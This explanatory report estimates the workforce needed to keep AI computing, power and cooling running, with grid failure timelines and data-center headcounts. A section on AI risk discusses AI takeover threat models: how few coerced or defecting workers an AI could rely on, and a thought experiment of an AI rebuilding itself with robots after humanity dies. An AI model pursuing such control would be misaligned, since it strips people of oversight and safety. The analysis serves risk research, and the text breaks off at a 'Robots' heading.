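# How many people it takes to keep AI computing, power and cooling running

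## Who keeps an AI system running, and why does their number matter?

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent is software that runs on chips built for AI calculations, called *accelerators*. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives. They are housed in data centers, large buildings that supply them with electricity, remove their heat and connect them to outside networks. An accelerator can compute only while it has power and cooling, and the machinery that supplies them leaks, trips, clogs and wears out.

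The people who operate, repair, fuel and eventually replace that machinery are the *core workforce*. Many of them work for gas producers, utilities, contractors and factories that otherwise have little to do with AI. A *support workforce* supplies, feeds, houses, treats, teaches and transports the core workforce. How many people each group needs depends on how long the AI has to keep running and how strictly "needs" is defined.

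### From the gas well to the cooling loop

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, gets its power from both on-site gas turbines and the grid, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Gathering pipelines carry the gas from wells to a processing plant, which removes contaminants and hydrocarbon liquids, and high-pressure pipelines then carry the dry gas across the country (Energy Information Administration, *Natural gas explained*). Well crews, processing-plant operators and compressor mechanics work along this route. Pipeline controllers monitor pressures and flows from a control room day and night.

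At the power plant, burning gas spins a turbine, which drives a generator. Plant operators start and stop the machines, read the gauges and divide the load among generators, usually on rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* lists 29,800 plant operators in the United States in 2025, plus 5,200 nuclear reactor operators. Mechanics and instrument technicians maintain the turbines.

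Power from the grid takes a longer route, through what the Energy Information Administration describes as a network of substations, transformers and power lines. The 8,600 dispatchers in the United States direct the flow. They write the switching orders that route current around a line under repair, and they respond when a line or transformer fails, before one failure causes others. Line workers climb the towers and repair the conductors. The key workers at substations, which change the voltage, are transformer repairers and relay technicians, who maintain the devices that detect a fault and cut the circuit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical and Electronics Installers and Repairers* puts the jobs in powerhouses, substations and relay work at 20,900.

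Inside the data center, electricians look after switchgear, batteries and backup generators, which typically burn diesel. The power goes to racks, which are metal cabinets a little over 2 meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Technicians swap failed servers, reseat cables and trace network faults.

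Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and air cannot remove it fast enough at such density. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water. The water flows out of the computer rooms to chillers, which work like large refrigerators and release the heat outdoors. Refrigeration mechanics, pipefitters and water-treatment technicians keep the cooling system running.

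### A campus of 1 gigawatt

Headcounts mean little unless the size of the site is fixed, so this report uses a *reference campus*, an AI data center site that draws 1 gigawatt in total, about the average electricity use of Seattle. That total includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, whereas companies often quote IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility draws 1.4 times its IT power at peak load.

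Abilene is slightly larger than the reference campus. It has eight buildings and a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its IT power at 824 megawatts and its cost at $31.2 billion, and estimates that the last two buildings began operating around the start of November 2026.

The developer, Crusoe (2025), announced up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building, which must mean 50,000 chips, although NVL72 is the name of the 72-chip rack. Fifty thousand racks at over 100 kilowatts each would draw more than 5 gigawatts per building. Epoch AI also reads the figure as a count of chips. Eight buildings would therefore hold up to 400,000 accelerators, or about 330,000 per gigawatt.

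The site's power budget is consistent with the count of 330,000 chips. By Epoch AI's ratios, 1 gigawatt of facility power leaves roughly 630 megawatts for servers. The chips fill about 4,600 racks, so each rack gets about 135 kilowatts, which fits the hardware's power needs. Much larger chip counts for the same site also circulate, such as Epoch AI's figure of 1.02 million "H100-equivalents" for Abilene, a unit that converts newer chips into the computing power of an older Nvidia model. The physical count is the relevant one for staffing because technicians have to replace physical chips.

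### Weeks, years, or without end

*Short-term operation* means keeping existing equipment running for days to months. During that time, a crew can use stored supplies and put off maintenance. It needs people to watch the control boards, throw the switches and restart equipment that trips, but not to make turbine blades or train apprentices. But gas turbines burn fuel as the pipeline delivers it, so a large part of the gas workforce is needed from the first day.

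*Operation from spares* extends this to years through repair and the gradual use of stored parts. Postponed maintenance now has to be done. Turbines need overhauls, storms bring down lines, pumps seize, and technicians replace failed servers until the spares run out. The system therefore needs the mechanics, line crews and relay technicians who were mostly unnecessary in a short emergency.

The staff also has to be replaced over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 3,400 openings a year among the 43,700 US plant operators, reactor operators and dispatchers, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is a turnover of about 8 percent a year, in jobs that typically take several years of on-site training to master.

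*Indefinite operation* means holding computing capacity constant without end. It takes many more people, because someone has to make new chips and replacement transformers, turbines and chillers. Making chips requires *fabs* (factories that build chips on silicon wafers), the machines inside the fabs, and the mines and chemical plants that supply them. The workforce also no longer grows in proportion to the size of the site. Twice as many racks need roughly twice as many technicians, but a fab needs much of its crew whether it supplies one campus or fifty.

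Growth is a fourth requirement and a harder one. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that an accelerator lasts five years. Keeping the reference campus at its current size then takes 66,000 new chips a year. Doubling it within a year takes 396,000, six times as many, because 330,000 additional chips are needed on top of the 66,000 replacements. It also takes a second set of buildings, chillers and power plants.

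Construction alone needs a large crew. About 3,000 workers were on the Abilene site in July 2025, and Converge Digest, a trade publication, reported an expected peak of nearly 5,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A workforce that could maintain today's AI hardware forever might still be far too small to expand it at anything like that rate.

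### How many people fill one chair

Much of this work goes on around the clock, so each seat in a control room needs more than one person to cover it. A *position* is one post that somebody must fill at every hour. A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time for a year. A week has 168 hours, so with a 40-hour working week, a position takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 FTEs, before allowing for sick leave.

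Miller (2011), in *Staffing of Regular, Cyclic 24/7 Operations*, a paper for the US pipeline safety regulator, calculates how many extra staff are needed to cover absences. He assumes 10 holidays and 14 days each of annual leave, sick leave and training, for a total of 52 days. Adding these to a 364-day year gives a multiplier of 416 ÷ 364 = 1.14, which raises the number of people needed per position from 4.2 to 4.8. This method slightly underestimates the staff needed because it spreads the absences over every day in the calendar. A 40-hour employee is due at work only about 260 days a year, so 52 days of absence are a fifth of their working days, and the number needed rises to 5.25. Five people per position is a fair round figure, and it is also Miller's minimum for a control room with a single desk.

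In an emergency the figure can fall to two people, each working 12 hours on and 12 hours off, or 84 hours a week, but it cannot stay there. When the pandemic threatened staffing at US reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *COVID-19 Related Exemptions from NRC Part 26 Regulations* (2020) allowed plants to schedule workers for up to 86 hours in any seven days, just enough for an 84-hour week. The normal limit is 72 hours, Utility Dive reported.

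But the exemption also capped 12-hour shifts at 14 days in a row and required six days off in every 30. One person can then cover at most 24 shifts, or 288 of the 720 hours in a 30-day period, so staffing one position around the clock takes 2.5 people. Each exemption lasted 60 days. These limits are for nuclear plants, where a tired operator's mistake can have serious consequences, and a gas plant in trouble might exceed them for a while.

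| Schedule | Average hours on shift per person per week | People per position |
|---|---|---|
| 12-hour shifts, no days off | 84 | 2 |
| 12-hour shifts within the 2020 reactor limits | 67 | 2.5 |
| 40-hour week, no absences | 40 | 4.2 |
| 40-hour week with leave, sickness and training | about 34 | about 5 |

Longer hours alone can thus cut a shift crew by half or more without removing any tasks. Counting five people per position can understate the staff a critical post needs. Miller advises against leaving one controller alone between 2 and 6 in the morning, because nobody is there to take over if that person falls ill or falls asleep, so the post may need two positions and ten people. Many other jobs are not shift positions, and multiplying them by five would inflate the total. A mechanic who overhauls pumps on weekdays, for example, is one FTE.

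### Employed, needed, and needed at the very least

Three different numbers can all pass for the answer to "how many people does it take?"

The number employed today is the easiest to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* lists 127,400 US line workers in 2024. About 30 percent of them, some 38,000, work for firms that build utility systems, and they spend much of their time on new lines. A large share of the others maintain wires to homes, shops and street lights.

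The second number is how many people the AI's own supply would need with present technology and normal standards of reliability. For line workers, it is clearly far below 127,400. For other trades, employment statistics can instead understate the number, because the count of plant operators leaves out the mechanics who overhaul the turbines, and no US figure includes the foreign workers who make the parts.

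The third number is how many people would still be needed after every possible step to reduce staff, including merging control rooms, using robots for inspections, training workers in several trades, and accepting more frequent outages. Staffing records can be used to estimate the second number fairly well, but the third always depends on judgment about things nobody has tried, so estimates of it should have wider error bars.

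### Why the number matters for AI risk

Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with humanity's and take control from it. Part of the question is how much such systems would still depend on people. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposed complete self-sufficiency as a milestone to replace the vague term "artificial general intelligence". An AI population meets this milestone if, after every human died at once, the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely with the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place.

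The definition requires AIs to keep themselves running indefinitely and to expand their hardware, with no human workers. To keep running, they must "battle entropy", Cotra's phrase for maintaining, repairing and eventually replacing that hardware. Capability alone is not enough, so a model that could run a power plant through robots does not qualify if humans still do the work and there are too few robots.

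An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would lose the people it needs to keep running, but an AI could take over without reaching it. Cotra notes that AIs could plausibly hold firm control while people went on doing key physical tasks. This leads to a weaker form of the milestone, which measures how many people a given AI population still needs and how skilled they have to be. She expects this form to be more useful for policy.

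Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss this version in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee expects full self-sufficiency much later than Cotra does. Cotra thinks it matters whether the number of people needed is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. A million workers in dozens of countries are much harder to recruit in secret or hold by force, and their refusal would be much harder to work around. Skill also matters, because an AI that can direct untrained people through cameras and earpieces can replace any of them who walk out, but it could not easily replace an experienced fab engineer.

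Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and she has called for a detailed map of the whole production chain to replace her guess. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, so her figure is very roughly a million people per gigawatt. Almost none of them could work at the data centers. If the guess is anywhere near right, the great majority work in factories, mines and the support workforce, and many of them would still be needed if the world's AI shrank to a single campus.

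## What would stop working first if nobody came to work?

If every worker from the gas well to the cooling loop stopped work at once, including remote staff, tasks that need a decision or a delivery every few hours would fail first, long before the hardware wore out. A campus that relies on the public grid would probably lose power within one to three days, with nearly all of its chips undamaged.

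Nobody has tested this, so the times below come from engineers' guesses, outages that overwhelmed the staff on duty, and equipment that already runs with few visits.

| What fails | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of supply and demand on the grid | First blackouts after 4–6 hours, most areas dark within 24 hours | One engineer's guess, and the speed of past blackouts |
| Fuel deliveries | 2–24 hours for coal, 1–3 days for gas | Size of coal bunkers, and experts' guesses about pipelines |
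| Power plants, through automatic shutdown | 12–18 hours for coal, up to weeks for hydro | Engineers' and operators' experience |
| Backup generators | 1–2 days after the grid fails | A magazine's estimate for generators at sites such as hospitals |
| Cooling | Minutes to 3 hours after the chillers stop | One outage in Sydney, adjusted for hotter racks |
| Servers | Years, if power and cooling continue | A two-year trial with 864 servers |

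### The grid

A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz in North America. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but people have to correct large ones.

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants across Texas. The state's grid lost 15,000 megawatts of generation in five hours, according to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator. Operators ordered the first cuts to customers at 1:20 in the morning and were cutting 20,000 megawatts by that evening. The cuts lasted nearly three days. Despite them, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, S&P Global (2021) reported. After nine minutes below that level, more generators would have disconnected, and the whole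 grid might have shut down.

Operators sometimes have even less time. Spain and Portugal lost all their power on April 28, 2025, when rising voltages caused one group of generators after another to disconnect, as ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and crews needed 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

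Both cases show how fast a grid can collapse once it is in trouble. They are little help in estimating how long an unattended grid would take to get into trouble, which could be many hours on a mild day without faults. But if nobody came to work, factories and offices would close, so demand would not follow its usual pattern, and too little demand also unbalances a grid. On July 22, 2026, a line failure in Virginia led data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts to switch to their own backup power without warning. Operators at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had to reduce generation quickly and restored the balance within nine minutes.

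An engineer who has spent many months in power plant control rooms gave a detailed estimate of how long a whole unattended grid would last, in a light-hearted answer to a reader's question about a zombie apocalypse (Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*). Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, instability in much of the system within 12, and darkness in most of the United States and Canada within 24. Una calls this a guess. It dates from a time when coal plants, which need the most attention, supplied about half of US electricity, so today's grid might last somewhat longer.

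### Fuel and power plants

Coal plants would run short of fuel first. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers last between 8 hours and a little over a day, but according to Una, a plant can start losing output after 2 to 4 hours. An alarm that needs an operator's response also sounds every 1 to 3 hours on average. Una therefore expects many coal plants to shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours.

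Gas plants, which matter more for AI campuses, need less attention. Una worked at one with simple turbines that ran practically unattended for three days at a time, with operators only lowering its output at night and raising it in the morning. Plants that also use the exhaust heat to make steam have more parts and might manage a day or two. Both kinds need pressure in the gas pipeline, which experts told Una they expected to last 1 to 3 days.

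The gas supply in turn needs electricity. During the Texas freeze, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. Frozen equipment was a major cause, but FERC found that power cuts at wells and processing plants also contributed, including some that operators had ordered to keep the grid from collapsing. Most pipelines had backup power and kept working, but in an unattended system that backup would run out.

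Nuclear and hydroelectric plants have far more fuel on site. A reactor can run about 500 days between refuelings, and a reservoir may hold weeks or months of water. Two nuclear operators told Una that a modern plant might run alone for a few days to a week, and Una estimates that hydro plants could run for days or weeks. Most of these plants would stop sooner, because a plant cannot deliver power to a grid that has collapsed. The 2003 blackout in North America shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours.

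A campus like Abilene, with gas turbines on site, could outlast the grid if the turbines can disconnect from it and carry the load alone. The campus would then run for as long as the pipeline holds its pressure, which is again 1 to 3 days.

### Backup power and cooling

When the grid fails, batteries carry a data center just long enough for its generators to start. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) estimates that most backup generators at hospitals, military bases and similar sites would last no more than one or two days without anyone to refill the tanks or check the oil. A data center with bigger tanks might run longer, but someone would still need to check the oil in its engines.

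The generators can also keep running when they are no longer needed. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a disturbance in July 2024 after which about 1,260 megawatts of data center load stayed off the grid for hours. At some sites, staff have to reconnect the data center by hand, so an unattended campus could burn all its diesel while the grid was still working.

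Cooling may fail before the power does. In August 2023, a brief voltage dip stopped all five running chillers for two data halls at a Microsoft site in Sydney, and only one of the two standby chillers worked. Three people were on site that night, too few to restart the chillers in time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The first alerts about failing storage and databases came 1 hour and 49 minutes after the dip, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in both halls 2 hours and 53 minutes after the dip. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site* reported that the company then temporarily raised the night team from three to seven.

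An AI data center would have much less time, because its racks give off about ten times as much heat as ordinary ones. A tenth of the Sydney interval is 17 minutes. That estimate is crude and probably too long, since Sydney still had one chiller running. Overheating would shut down the campus without destroying most of it, because sensors slow an accelerator that gets too hot and then switch it off.

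### Two years on the seafloor

Servers themselves can go a long time without repair. In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube containing 864 servers and filled with dry nitrogen to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and left it there for two years. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of 855 servers failed under water (Microsoft gives a slightly different total number of servers), compared with eight of 135 on land. The failure rates were 0.7 percent and 5.9 percent. Because so few servers failed, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from about 3 to 24. The sealed servers almost certainly did better, but "eight times" is a rough estimate.

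Microsoft's team suspects that the servers benefited from nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and from having nobody there to bump the hardware. The trial changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated. The result on land is nearly as relevant to an unattended data center, because about 94 percent of those servers needed no replacement either. Losing power would matter far more to an AI than losing 6 percent of its servers.

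But Natick tested only the servers, and people kept everything around them working. The Orkney grid supplied the power, cold seawater carried off the heat, and Microsoft's staff monitored the tube from land. The servers also predate racks of 100 kilowatts or more, and today's accelerators may well fail faster. Microsoft planned to leave failed servers switched off and replace the whole set about every five years, so even this design eventually needed people. The company has since dropped the idea, although its head of cloud operations said it had worked.

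### Power plants that run without staff on site

Some power plants already run for days or weeks with nobody there. In an article from about 1998, Janet Wood reported that the US utility Niagara Mohawk had operated 72 small hydro units remotely since 1981. Ontario Hydro planned to have one operator control 26 units. Mobile crews would visit each plant weekly and shut it down for full maintenance every two years. But BC Hydro ran none of its small plants remotely, and one delegate at an industry conference estimated that his own plant needed more than 80 hours of operator time a week.

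Wind turbines go longer between repairs. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) analyzed maintenance records from 280 onshore turbines in 31 wind farms. The turbines generated 15,009 records over 9.16 years, or about one per turbine every two months. If every record marked a random fault that would have stopped the turbine for good, half the turbines would have stopped after about six weeks. The real figure is probably longer, because some records are for inspections, upgrades or work on parts that had not yet failed. Most of these turbines are also old, between 17 and 22 years.

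Solar panels have no moving parts unless they track the sun. The weak point of a solar plant is the inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Inverter failures cause most of the unplanned downtime at solar plants, according to Wei, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation*. The 43 repair times they collected from the field averaged 216 days and ranged from 1 to 690. Much of that time is spent waiting for paperwork, parts and a free repair line. A large solar plant has many inverters, so it can keep producing after some fail, but repair times don't show how quickly it would lose them all.

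All of these plants had a staffed control room somewhere, and most fed a staffed grid. They are good evidence that the machines can run for weeks or months between visits, but weaker evidence about what happens when no one answers an alarm.

### A campus with its own solar panels and batteries

Solar panels and batteries would remove the first two problems in the table, since the campus wouldn't need fuel deliveries or outside operators to balance supply and demand. According to National Geographic's article, a small independent grid with solar or wind power, batteries and automatic controls could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. That range is too wide to plan with, and the article was about communities, which use far less power than an AI campus.

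Supplying the reference campus with 1 gigawatt around the clock would take at least 4 gigawatts of solar panels, if they average a quarter of their rated output, which is typical of a sunny site. Batteries would have to hold 16 gigawatt-hours to cover 16 hours without useful sun, and much more to cover several cloudy days. An AI could get by with less if it slowed down at night.

A voltage dip like the one in Sydney could also stop the chillers and pumps on a campus with a private grid, and someone might have to restart them by hand. No one has left such a campus unattended to see how long it would run, but a reasonable guess is weeks to months before a fault in the cooling or the controls stopped most of it, compared with one to three days for a campus on the public grid. Some racks might keep running much longer.

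### Byrnes and the scavenging robots

An exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write, centered on the difference between the two power sources. A critic argued that robots, solar cells and chips all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots can build more robots from scrap, and whenever they salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself.

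Byrnes asked what would break so soon. Solar cells can last 30 years, and he expects carefully kept chips to last for decades too. Hundreds of millions of chips would be available in homes and data centers. The AI would have plenty of time to work out how to make new ones, perhaps with simpler methods than the industry uses today.

The critic answered that the grid would collapse within days and the generators would then fail, leaving the AI without power within two weeks at most. For a grid-connected campus this is right, and two weeks is if anything generous. But Byrnes had included the solar panel so that his AI would not need a grid. He granted that many home solar systems switch off when the grid does, but thought a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and other common parts. The critic then admitted missing that the AI ran on solar power alone, and agreed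 that on that assumption it could rebuild its supply chains, painfully and slowly, and would be an existential threat if its goals conflicted with humanity's.

The critic gave up the claim about power only for this scenario, and the argument about data centers on the grid still stands. The two scenarios also differ greatly in scale. Byrnes thinks a future kind of AI could match a human while running on something like one gaming chip, which a few solar panels could power. An AI that needs even one of today's racks, at about 135 kilowatts, would need a small solar farm.

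The larger assumption is about what the robots can do. Byrnes points to a $20,000 student-built robot that has no fingers but can vacuum, make coffee and cook under a person's remote control, and to impressive mechanical hands that engineers have made from ordinary parts. This is a fair argument that cheap hardware can do a lot with a good enough mind in charge, but it does not show that such a robot can take panels off a roof, work outdoors for months, or replace a worn motor in another robot. Byrnes says that if one robot breaks, another can repair it, but with only two, a second breakdown during the repair would end the project. The robots would multiply only if each one could build or restore more than one other from scrap before it wore out, and neither side had measurements of that.

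## How many people run an AI data center and its cooling?

Published headcounts for large data centers range from about 5 to 250 people per 100 megawatts. Much of that variation depends on who counted and why. Adding up the tasks suggests that a lean crew for the reference campus would total about 150 people, which is near the bottom of the range relative to the campus's power.

### The jobs

About half the people at a typical Virginia data center work for the company that runs it, and the rest are contractors who work there full time, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state legislature. The company's staff includes managers, engineers, server technicians and maintenance workers. The contractors are mostly electricians, pipefitters and security guards.

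Facility engineers, who maintain the power and cooling equipment, usually need at least three years' experience, according to *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (Rumage, 2026). Many server technicians learn on the job. A large campus also needs network engineers, as well as controls specialists for the sensors and software that run the pumps and breakers. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), a blog post by an Oracle executive, also lists a logistics team that orders parts and receives shipments. Outside firms send specialists a few times a year for jobs such as overhauling a chiller, and a site's headcount may not include them.

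*The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a staffing forecast by the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, lists the roles that most large sites need at all hours, on site or on call: security guards, operations managers, facility engineers, refrigeration technicians, mechanics and controls technicians. At an AI campus, the racks may overheat within about 17 minutes of a chiller failure, so being on call is too slow for some of these roles. Someone who can restart a chiller and someone who can safely operate high-voltage switchgear have to be on site all night, but repairs to a failed server can wait until morning.

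Electrical skills are among the hardest to find. In Uptime's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 53 percent of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The share reporting a gap in electrical skills rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 38 percent. Power problems cause more than half of the serious outages that operators report. Only about one operator in seven has any racks above 50 kilowatts, so few people have worked with racks like those on the reference campus.

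### Headcounts per 100 megawatts

Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, including contractors. Virginia's data centers draw about 5,050 megawatts and cover 63 million square feet, or 80 watts per square foot. At that rate, a typical building would draw 20 megawatts and have 250 workers per 100 megawatts. But JLARC estimates a little over 8,000 jobs for the whole state, or about 160 per 100 megawatts. The statewide figure is the better guide because it doesn't depend on what counts as a typical building.

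Bloomberg News (2025) found a guarantee of 57 full-time jobs in city documents for Abilene. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) anticipated at least 50 jobs per building, or 400 for eight buildings. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) put the expected number at about 300. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) promises nearly 1,700 jobs across both the campus and a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby.

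According to the same fact sheet, a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have more than 1,600 jobs. Vantage, the campus's developer, told the county to expect 250 jobs (The Albany News, *Data center plans move forward in Shackelford County*). The campus has a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts (Cox, *Vantage Data Centers to Invest $25B for Mega-Campus in Shackelford County, Texas*).

Rumage reports 200 permanent jobs at Google's 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City. That number is provisional, because Axios' *Google confirms $10B Project Mica in KC* (2026) reported two weeks later that permanent job counts were not yet available.

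| Site and source | People | Megawatts | People per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, typical building (JLARC) | 50 | about 20 | 250 |
| Virginia, whole state (JLARC) | over 8,000 | 5,050 | 160 |
| Abilene, guaranteed (Bloomberg News) | 57 | 1,200 | 5 |
| Abilene, expected (Construction Owners) | 300 | 1,200 | 25 |
| Abilene with expansion (Oracle) | nearly 1,700 | 1,800 | 94 |
| Google, Kansas City (Rumage) | 200 | 500 | 40 |
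| Shackelford, developer's figure (The Albany News) | 250 | 1,400 | 18 |
| Shackelford, tenant's figure (Oracle) | over 1,600 | 1,400 | 114 |
| Stargate, Wisconsin (Rumage) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

### Why the figures differ so much

The lowest number in the table, for Abilene, is a contractual minimum. A company that wants a tax break has good reason to promise fewer jobs than it expects to create. *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026) reports that the contract for Oracle's campus in New Mexico requires 775 permanent jobs, while the company expects about 1,500. The Abilene requirement of 57 jobs also dates from when only a first phase of 200 megawatts was under way, and even then the developer expected more than 100. The figure of 57 is uncertain, because *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025), Best of AI's online summary of a Business Insider article, gives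 the requirement as 357.

Contractors and tenants probably explain part of the gap at Shackelford. Vantage will run the buildings and Oracle will fill them with servers, so Vantage's figure of 250 may cover only the building staff. Neither company has published a breakdown that shows whom the figure covers.

Some counts also include power plant workers. Bloomberg News reported that the developer's figure of more than 100 jobs at Abilene included turbine plant operators. The Shackelford campus will also generate its own electricity, with gas engines. Workers who run these plants belong in the total for power plants, and including them here would count them twice.

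The remaining possible explanation is promotion. Oracle's numbers come from a fact sheet and blog posts that promote its campuses to local communities. In July 2026 the company had not started hiring permanent staff in New Mexico, so the highest figures for AI campuses are forecasts. A US Senate inquiry that was much more critical than Oracle found a similar rate, about 100 jobs at a 100-megawatt site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. Companies refused to give the senators their data.

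Virginia's rates per megawatt are high for a different reason, because its buildings use less power per square foot. Abilene has about 4 million square feet for 1.2 gigawatts, or 300 watts per square foot, nearly four times Virginia's average. Abilene would need 800 people at one worker per 5,000 square feet, the rate in JLARC's typical building, and 1,900 at Virginia's statewide rate per megawatt. Floor area seems the better guide, since a guard or an electrician covers a building however much power its racks use, but even 800 may be too many. Latitude Media reported that a Vantage site near Reno has 73 permanent positions for 1.1 million square feet. At that rate Abilene would need about 265, close to the 300 expected there.

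### Uptime's 2.3 million workers

Ascierto and colleagues forecast that the world's data centers would need nearly 2.3 million full-time-equivalent workers by 2025. Scaling up from Northern Virginia gives a far smaller estimate of about 50,000 people worldwide. The region has 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity and about 80 percent of Virginia's data centers, so it may have about 6,400 of the state's 8,000 data center workers. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, used the same approach for the United States and got as few as 23,000 permanent jobs in 2024.

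Uptime's total includes people who design and build data centers, but they are a minority. Small sites affect the total more, because the forecast covers data centers that banks, retailers and other companies run for themselves (though not server closets), and even a small one needs a technician and an electrician. Rumage writes that an average facility of 2 to 5 megawatts might employ 30 people, which is 600 to 1,500 per 100 megawatts.

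The forecast also estimates how many people well-run, fully staffed sites would need, rather than how many they employ. It covers more than 230 roles, including corporate planning, and many of those posts stay empty. These differences may still not explain a more than 40-fold gap. The estimate of 50,000 is probably too low, because reported capacity likely leaves out many company-owned sites. But Uptime's number is of little use for an AI campus, since the model assumes racks of 6 to 8 kilowatts and excludes liquid-cooled sites.

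### How many chips fail in a day

A standard rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays of four, and technicians typically pull out the whole tray to deal with a bad accelerator. The reference campus has 330,000 accelerators in about 83,000 trays.

Meta's training run for Llama 3, which the company described in 2024, gives a high estimate of the failure rate. The run used 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, and unexpected faults interrupted it 419 times in 54 days. About half of the interruptions came from faulty GPUs or their memory. Those faults are equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips failing in a year, or 80 a day at the reference campus. Some of them probably cleared after a restart, so fewer chips would have needed replacing. Newer and hotter chips could fail more often.

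A low estimate comes from Microsoft's Project Natick trial, where about 3 percent of the ordinary servers on land failed each year. If whole trays failed only that often, the campus would have 7 failures a day.

A repair might take two hours of a technician's time, including finding the fault, fetching a replacement, checking the coolant connectors and testing the tray. At that rate, 80 repairs a day take 160 hours. After leave and sickness, a full-time technician works about 34 hours a week, or nearly 5 hours per calendar day, so the campus needs 33 technicians. With 7 repairs a day, it needs 3. Cables, network switches and power supplies fail too, and doubling the numbers to allow for them gives a range of 6 to 66 technicians. The two hours are a guess, but even if repairs took four hours, the campus would need no more than about 130.

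Broken hardware therefore can't explain a staff of 1,000 or more. To keep 1,000 technicians busy with two-hour repairs, the campus would need about 2,400 failures a day, enough for every tray to fail ten times a year.

Operators can also leave failed machines switched off and deal with them later, which Ascierto and colleagues call "fail in place." At 80 failures a day, if a crew came once a month, at most 3 percent of the trays would be dead when it arrived. The total repair hours would stay the same, but nobody would have to do repairs at night.

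The campus could avoid all repair work by never fixing anything, but the computing capacity it lost would depend heavily on the failure rate. At the low rate, it loses 3 percent of its capacity in the first year. At the high rate, about 30 percent of trays have at least one bad chip by the end of that year. The campus then loses 9 percent of its capacity if the other three chips in each of those trays keep working, and 30 percent if they don't.

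### Pumps, leaks and chillers

Liquid cooling adds plumbing to the technician's job. Each tray has at least one connector for incoming coolant and one for outgoing coolant, so the campus has more than 165,000 connectors, any of which can leak onto electronics. Workers replace worn pump seals, clean filters, test leak sensors, and check the coolant for bacteria and signs of corrosion.

Water treatment is a small job at a site like Abilene because its closed-loop cooling system does not evaporate water. Oracle expects maintenance of the system to use about 12,625 gallons per building per year, or 35 gallons a day. Cooling towers, which do evaporate water, need much more attention because minerals build up and bacteria grow in them.

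The size of the cooling crew depends mainly on the number of cooling machines. At the reference campus, these machines have to remove about 700 megawatts of heat from the computing equipment. If each pumping unit serves 1.5 megawatts and each chiller removes 2, the campus has about 820 machines. If two people spend a day on each machine every three months, the work takes about 30 full-time workers. That covers routine maintenance but not making new pumps and chillers, which happens in factories elsewhere.

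Routine care is also the part that a crew can postpone. It cannot postpone restarting chillers after a voltage dip.

### Robots

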